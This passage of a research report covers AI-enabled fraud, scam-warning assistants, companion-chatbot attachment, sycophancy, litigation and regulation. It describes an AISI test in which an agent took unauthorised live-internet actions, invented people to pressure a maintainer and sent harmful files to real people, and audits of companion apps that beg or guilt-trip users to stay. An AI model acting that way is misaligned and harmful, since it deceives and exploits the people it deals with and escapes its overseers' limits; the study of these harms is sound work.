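*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes another experiment, in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, and 124 people played a game where they had to persuade a target. o3 did better than the people when the persuader already knew what the target knew and wanted, but worse when the persuader had to find this out during the conversation. Extracting a fact and working out how to use it are different skills, so the results of both experiments can be right. This weakness may matter little to a criminal who gives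 the model a profile of the victim beforehand, as the phishing tools do.

### Why nobody knows how much fraud AI runs

Official figures show a huge amount of fraud but little about AI's part in it. Heiding and colleagues cite the FBI's complaint centre, which received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so AI can't explain the whole rise. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted just over a million attacks in the first three months of 2025. Francia and colleagues point out that such sources count different things (complaints, attacks or confirmed breaches), so they can't show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

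*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. The true total is probably much higher, because victims seldom know whether a language model wrote the message that fooled them. The review also cites an industry finding that 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. This is a share of emails rather than victims, and it may include emails in which criminals used AI only to correct the grammar.

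The same review also cites an industry report for the claim that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. These are exactly the numbers from Heiding and colleagues' trial, so a result from two groups of about 25 volunteers seems to have been repeated as a statistic about real crime.

AI companies publish threat reports on accounts they have caught and banned. These reports can prove that criminals use a method, and often show how they use it. But a company sees only its own service, and finds only the misuse it can recognise. A scam worker who asks for a friendly message in better Spanish looks like any other customer. A criminal who runs a freely available model on a private computer, the setup Czybik and colleagues used, doesn't appear in any company's records. A rise in banned accounts could therefore mean more crime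 or better detection.

In July 2026, AISI tested whether AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into approving it. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

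Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. AISI doesn't know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. OpenAI said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). The incident shows that an agent can start social engineering by itself, but the setting was too unusual for the ten runs in 122 to indicate how often agents do so elsewhere.

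Even with perfect records, the rate of AI fraud would depend on what counts as AI fraud. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, every recent interviewee described using ChatGPT daily, but people still ran the scams. A count of AI-assisted fraud would include all of these scams, while a count of fraud run by AI would, as far as the researchers could tell, include none of them.

### Assistants that warn the target

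The same models could also protect people by reading a conversation as it happens and warning them. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 300 invented conversations between a would-be renter and someone offering a home. The offer was a scam in 240 of them and genuine in 60. At up to five points in each conversation, the model could let it continue, suggest checking something, warn the renter or stop the exchange. It also had to name what was wrong.

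| Model | Scams in which it stepped in | Scams in which it first stepped in for the right reason | False alarms in genuine conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

None of the five models ever encouraged a renter to take the harmful action, so even Qwen2.5-7B, which never stepped in, would have passed a safety test that looked only for bad advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five, did far better, and whenever it stepped in, it did so before the scammer asked for documents or money.

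An assistant needs to identify the right problem because that determines what the renter should check. The models had particular trouble with scammers who used real details about a person or company but had no control over the property. Claude intervened in 51 of these 60 scams, but the first problem it named was the right one in only 16. If an assistant wrongly tells the renter to check that a letting agent exists, the renter may find a genuine agent and pay the deposit more confidently.

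Even with a false alarm rate of 1.7%, most of the best assistant's warnings could be wrong. If 10,000 renters used it and 100 of them were talking to scammers, it would catch about 96 of the scams but also raise about 165 false alarms. The 1.7% comes from a single mistake in 60 genuine conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, which would mean about 500 false alarms. Heiding and colleagues' test of email detection also included few legitimate messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on the 18 legitimate ones.

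The scammers in Xu and colleagues' test sent fixed messages, but a real scammer could respond to a warning, perhaps by telling the renter that these assistants are always wrong. Tests in which one model plays the scammer and another the target allow for such replies. Like Xu and colleagues' test, though, they have no human victims, so it is unknown how many people would heed a warning about someone they had come to trust. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, shoppers picked sponsored books nearly as often when the chatbot labelled them as sponsored as when it did not.

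Some protections don't depend on the target noticing anything. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin research institute where some of Czybik and colleagues work, recommends making personal information harder to link online and training staff on personalised attacks. It also advises organisations to assume some accounts will be compromised and to limit in advance what an intruder could do with them.

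## Emotional attachment to companion chatbots

In Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment, participants came to trust an AI friend more than a human one. Companies that sell companion chatbots openly make a business of winning the same kind of trust. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of those users had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship.

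### How a chatbot becomes clingy

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a bad day at work. The chatbot replies warmly, he feels better, and he comes back the next evening. Each visit lets the company show him another advertisement or gives him another reason to keep his subscription. When the company compares two versions of the chatbot, it keeps the one that people return to more often. If a version that acts hurt when users say goodnight keeps people using it longer, the company can end up choosing it even if nobody there wanted that behavior.

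Training can have the same effect. Developers train models to produce replies that users rate highly, and Kirk and colleagues point out that these ratings usually come from single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. They also used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking or claiming to have feelings. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. This rise is consistent with training on user ratings making models warmer, although some developers may have decided to make their products friendlier.

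Engagement is how often and how long people talk to a chatbot. Attachment is an emotional bond with it, which shows when people are sad to part from it. Dependence means needing the chatbot even when it gives little pleasure or does harm. Sycophancy is the chatbot's tendency to agree with people to please them. Engagement alone can be a misleading measure of attachment, because a programmer can spend six hours a day with an assistant and feel no attachment to it, while a widower may be deeply attached to a companion he talks to only on Sundays.

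### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of the very long ones. They then audited six popular companion apps to see how each responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o simulated the user, exchanging four messages with the app before announcing that it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them independently marked which were manipulative.

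The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, produced none. Flourish carried no advertisements and sold no extras at the time, which fits the commercial explanation, but it is only one app.

The audit can't show why the other apps produced pleading replies. On three of them, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users write many of the characters on Character.ai. A possessive reply may have come from a character someone wrote to be possessive, or from a model imitating romantic fiction, rather than from an effort to keep people online.

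De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

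| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
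| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

The audit's percentages add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics. A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, was rare, and the researchers didn't run experiments on it.

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got an ordinary goodbye hardly stayed at all, and the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half. Participants had also said goodbye only because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less keen to leave than people with a real reason to go.

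Curiosity and anger helped explain why participants kept sending messages after saying they were leaving, but enjoyment and guilt didn't. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. Three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Just after a chatbot "grabbed" one person by the arm, they offered to come back after eight in the evening. A company that measured success by counting messages would have counted all of these conversations as successes.

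Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit the app. People stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. They rated this hint as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but it didn't make them detectably more inclined to quit the app or criticise it to others. Customer complaints would therefore push companies from the crudest tactics towards the most effective one. The hint also works without an existing bond. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

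### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Attachment takes longer to form, so researchers have to follow people for weeks. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a way of chatting (typing, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

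After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice finished slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent on it than people who typed, though these advantages faded among heavy users. People given personal topics finished slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's most worrying result, but participants chose how long to talk, so the randomisation doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. The team adjusted for participants' initial loneliness, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but without a group that used no chatbot, the team couldn't tell whether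 ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, had caused the fall.

Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, randomised the chatbot's warmth. They took the freely available model Llama-3.1-70B and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of that pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of the 2,028 people in the main trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or politics.

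In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. Attachment grew over the same period. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Users of the warm versions rated their sadness 6 points higher on average, and it rose faster. Yet participants felt less understood over time, especially by the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the way addicts can want something more while liking it less.

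The comparison needs some caution because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot, and people are often sad when something ends. When offered the chance to say a final goodbye, 44% of all participants took it, but users of warm versions did so no more often overall than users of cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by their individual trends, and 23% showed growing sadness at parting and falling enjoyment. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. Among people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version, there was about one extra person for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold version. Most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too, and the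 pattern isn't a diagnosis of dependence.

The warm versions slightly improved people's mood immediately after each chat, but a month of use made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional matters ended with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. These comparisons are between kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation, so they don't show whether people would have done better without a chatbot.

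Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put people off. In warmth, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway between unaltered Llama and the level that produced the most attachment. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats made little difference. Using a warm version also made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. A companion that says it will be lonely is more likely to deceive someone who believes AI is conscious, so a month of using a warm version could make such pleas more deceptive.

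A company that tested these versions for a single session would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm ones a month later. It would also not measure how sad people would be to lose them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can be sycophantic without being warm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. This appears to mean percentage points, in which case the models endorsed roughly 87% of actions in everyday advice questions, while people endorsed 39%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

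In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. On a seven-point scale, one conversation with the model that took their side made people about one point more certain that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

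Another experiment varied the chatbot's tone separately. A friendly, human-like style had no significant effect on how people judged a quarrel, so making a sycophantic chatbot more formal would not remove this harm. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't protect them either, although they trusted it less than advice they believed came from a person.

The experiments had no neutral adviser. The comparison model criticised what people had done, and that criticism may explain part of the difference. Some participants in the real quarrels may also have been right not to apologise. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined quarrels, because Cheng and colleagues took them from Reddit posts that readers had already judged.

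*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-week experiment. By the end, people were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic AI as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Given a choice of styles, most people chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Training a model on such choices will therefore tend to make it more sycophantic. People may also act on the advice. In an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following an AI's suggestions about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

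### Do companions relieve loneliness?

De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, also led the research in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). Participants talked to a companion every day for a week, and their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to about 29 afterwards. They had expected less relief than they got. Loneliness also declined over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins made people feel cared for.

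Even brief relief from loneliness is valuable, but longer trials have found less of it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, the 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or on their relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial found no sign, in an ordinary group of volunteers, of the benefits that companion makers advertise or the harms that critics fear, though it was too small to rule out a modest effect either way.

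Surveys often make companion chatbots look worse than they are because lonely people are more likely to use them. Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 adults are lonely, and an app has no effect on anyone who uses it. If 30% of the lonely adults and 10% of the others use the app, it has 140 users, of whom 60 (43%) are lonely. Among the 860 non-users, 140 (16%) are lonely. A survey would find loneliness far more common among users, even though the app didn't cause it. The same problem can hide a benefit, since users might have been even lonelier without the app. The gap can be large in practice. The same review cites a study in which 90% of students who used an early AI companion were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students.

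Following the same people over time only partly solves the problem of telling cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. But the follow-up survey measured all three at once, so chatbots may have crowded out friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have turned to chatbots. Heavy use at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing a year later.

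Random assignment prevents loneliness from influencing who uses the chatbot. Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Some participants said they asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who responded.

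This is the clearest causal evidence that AI use can displace human contact, but it is weak evidence about romance or friendship with a chatbot because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Participants also knew which group they were in, and about a quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The break helped light and heavy users about equally. If long hours with ChatGPT made people lonely, heavy users should have gained more, so this is some reason to doubt that Fang and colleagues' result about daily use is causal.

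### Deaths, delusions and the courts

Researchers can't ethically give a sycophantic chatbot to a suicidal teenager or to someone in a manic episode. The evidence about the worst outcomes therefore comes from case reports and from lawsuits in which grieving families or injured users make allegations that companies dispute.

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app company's review of court records. The case that went furthest was Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that its app had caused her 14-year-old son's death. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims.

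In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, without deciding whether they were true. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, and Garcia's case ended on 15 October 2026 with no option for her to bring it again. Three other families' suits against the company also ended in settlements that month, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October.

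Newer suits mostly concern general assistants. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. Moen found no rulings in these state cases. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, announced three suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on a school laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

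The experiments on sycophancy make the allegations about delusions plausible, since a model that endorses an unfair act may also endorse a false belief. But those experiments studied quarrels among the general public, not psychosis. Proving that a chatbot caused a particular death is also harder than showing that it wrote something dreadful, because a person whose crisis is deepening for other reasons may confide in a chatbot more. And with hundreds of millions of people using companion services, some users would die by suicide each year whatever the chatbots wrote, so a count of deaths can't show whether chatbots caused any of them.

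Chat logs could at least show whether the chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help or kept them talking when they tried to leave. A company's internal records could show whether it knew about the danger and what it rewarded the chatbot for in training. In Garcia's case, both sides could have challenged that evidence at trial, but they settled first.

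## Laws and company rules on manipulative chatbots

Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided how far a companion app may go to keep a user talking. Legislators have begun to write rules instead. As of December 2026, the European Union bans AI systems from manipulating people of any age in ways likely to cause significant harm. American states have much more detailed protections for minors than for adults, for whom they mostly require only notices and suicide precautions.

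### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. A company breaks it only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. This means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
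- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* advise reading the ban narrowly because these fines are the highest in the Act.

The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques, but the guidelines answer two of the questions that divide philosophers. Manipulation need not be hidden, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't control or resist, so a guilt trip could qualify. Nobody at the company has to intend the manipulation either. But if it is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions, the provider probably hasn't violated the ban.

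The European Commission borrows from consumer law to judge whether a technique distorts behaviour. A regulator must show that the technique was likely to change people's decisions, but needn't prove that it did. The regulator usually considers how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but if a chatbot tailors its manipulation to one person, it can consider that person instead. EU judges have also held that a trader can mislead people with accurate information by presenting it in a distorting way, which could cover the pension chatbot with its sixty true statistics.

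Significant harm is often the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The false deadline in Ruth's case was a deceptive technique and probably changed her decision, but getting store credit instead of a $40 refund is hardly significant harm. The case for significant harm would be stronger if a million customers were told the same lie.

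### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A law that came into force in July delayed other parts of the Act, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for the rules on high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people. Breaching Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*. A chatbot that is labelled as an AI can still break Article 5 if it manipulates people.

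Survey experiments suggest that such notices do little to weaken persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost ten points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten of the people who saw one believed it. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result in their experiments on advice about quarrels.

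*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) found a far larger effect in a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%, and customers were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable. The effect may be smaller now, since the chatbots of 2019 were much cruder than today's. It may also have been larger than in surveys because people can hang up on an unexpected sales call, while survey participants are paid to finish.

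A notice may therefore protect people mainly by giving them a reason to leave before they hear the pitch. It would be less useful to people who opened a companion app because they wanted to talk to an AI, and it wouldn't help the victims of a scammer who ignores the law.

### What American states require

The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. They must also publish and follow a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. *SB 243* also requires annual reports on these procedures from July 2027 and lets injured people sue.

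New York has required a notice for every user since November 2025. The New York State Legislature's *General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice when a conversation with an AI companion begins, though this opening notice need not appear more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users can't sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

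A second New York law regulates what chatbots may say to minors. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 unsafe features, including claiming to feel human emotions, making emotional appeals, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings and encouraging secrecy. A chatbot also can't use personal matters that a child mentioned in an earlier session. The law covers general assistants as well as companion apps, but not customer service chatbots that can't discuss anything else. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

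Some of these terms are vague. A policy analyst quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. On a strict reading, a homework assistant that praises a mediocre essay might violate the law.

California added a second law in September 2026. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, Levy reports.

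Washington State comes closest to regulating the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. From January 2027, the state legislature's *ESHB 2225* will require operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, but only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors.

By late August 2026, Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states.

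### What the federal government has done

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement, how they approve their chatbots' characters and how they test for harm to children (Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025) gives the full list). The companies had 45 days to answer. The orders weren't enforcement actions (Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*), so the companies had to hand over information but didn't have to change their products.

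Congress hasn't passed a law on companion chatbots. In June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to approve the KIDS Act, which would make chatbots disclose that they are AI. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes a competing Senate package with important differences. Two Senate bills on chatbots, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, had passed committee by late August, according to Gluck and Fryc. Another Senate bill would ban companion chatbots for minors.

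### How AI companies treat persuasion

The EU places extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess each of these models for four risks. One is harmful manipulation, defined as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. They must also decide what level of risk they will accept, test the model against it and report to the Commission's AI Office.

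Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the code, but they have treated persuasion differently in their own safety frameworks. Google DeepMind has an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. It tested Gemini 3 Pro for this risk using the methods from Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. King says the effects of AI conversations on people need study as models get better at conversation.

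OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, and the company rated GPT-4o a borderline medium risk in that category. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category, saying it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only risks of severe harm that are measurable and would be either sudden or impossible to remedy. A gradual change in what millions of people believe fits those criteria poorly, even if it matters a great deal. Later that year, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

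Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold, saying the capability wasn't yet understood well enough. Recent large experiments have weakened that reason, though it still isn't clear whether a threshold should measure changes in opinion or in behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, does forbid persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses. It also tells Claude to be suspicious of any influence on someone that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

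### A companion that begs adults to stay

Suppose an adult says goodnight to a companion app, and it replies that it will be lonely and begs them to stay. The app has already told the user that it is an AI, and it has the required suicide precautions.

| Rule | Does it prohibit the plea? |
|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Only if significant harm is reasonably likely |
| EU duty to disclose AI | No, because the app has disclosed it |
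| California's SB 243 | No |
| New York's notice law | No, if the app repeats the notice every three hours |
| New York's law on unsafe features, from January 2027 | Only if the app hasn't properly checked that the user is an adult |
| Washington's law, from January 2027 | No, because it bans such techniques only for minors |
| Consumer protection law | Possibly |
| AI companies' risk thresholds | No, because they concern severe harm and bind only the companies that set them |

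Under the EU's ban, the plea could well count as a manipulative technique, but harm is harder to establish. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially suicidal. Yet according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's guidelines also list companions designed to be engaging as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they don't manipulate users. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, this kind of plea kept people for an average of 42 seconds, a trivial delay on any one night. A regulator would have to show that repeated pleas do lasting damage, and Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found growing attachment but no detectable change in emotional health.

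A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

New York's new law affects adults because an operator may offer the unsafe features only to users it has established are adults, and it can't just take their word for it. From January, an app that shows a 40-year-old New Yorker messages pleading with them to stay will break the law if the operator hasn't checked their age. After that check, the law allows these messages, even every night.

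Consumer protection law may be a better route, because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision, which under the Commission's 2021 guidance includes the decision to keep using a service. American federal and state laws also prohibit deceptive practices, and the eight states suing OpenAI rely on such state laws. A regulator could argue that the app deceives users by claiming to feel lonely when it doesn't. The company would presumably reply that everyone knows software doesn't get lonely. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot made people more inclined to believe AI is conscious, which would be useful evidence against that defence.

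## How closely simulated users match real people

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must test their most capable models for harmful manipulation. Simulated users let them run thousands of test conversations without harming anyone, but the results are useful only if simulated users respond roughly as people would. Researchers have checked this by giving both groups the same tasks and by comparing simulated messages with real users' messages. Most simulated users are wordier, more polite and more patient than people, and they hardly ever quit a conversation.

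### How τ-bench works

Many of the comparisons use *τ-bench*, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues that tests customer service agents with simulated customers. It contains 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. A program grades each conversation pass or fail by checking the final state of the database and searching the agent's messages for specific text.

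Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep the task, the agent and the scoring the same. Any consistent change in the agent's score then comes from the change of customer.

However, the benchmark can't show whether a customer would lose interest. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the simulator gets its goal from the instructions and sends the stop marker only when the agent has met that goal. People who take the simulator's place are also pursuing a goal that someone else gave them.

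The scoring program has a weakness too, in that it often disagrees with the people who played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that these people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that the program passed. The program isn't necessarily wrong when they disagree, because a customer may not notice that an agent has broken the company's policy.

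### Real people on the same tasks

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model simulating the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on the retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore raise its agent's score by almost nine percentage points without changing the agent.

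The team then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. The tasks came from six difficulty levels, from those where the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer to those where it had always succeeded. To measure how misleading the simulator was, the researchers compared success rates at each level:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

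Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The formula depends only on the size of each gap, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

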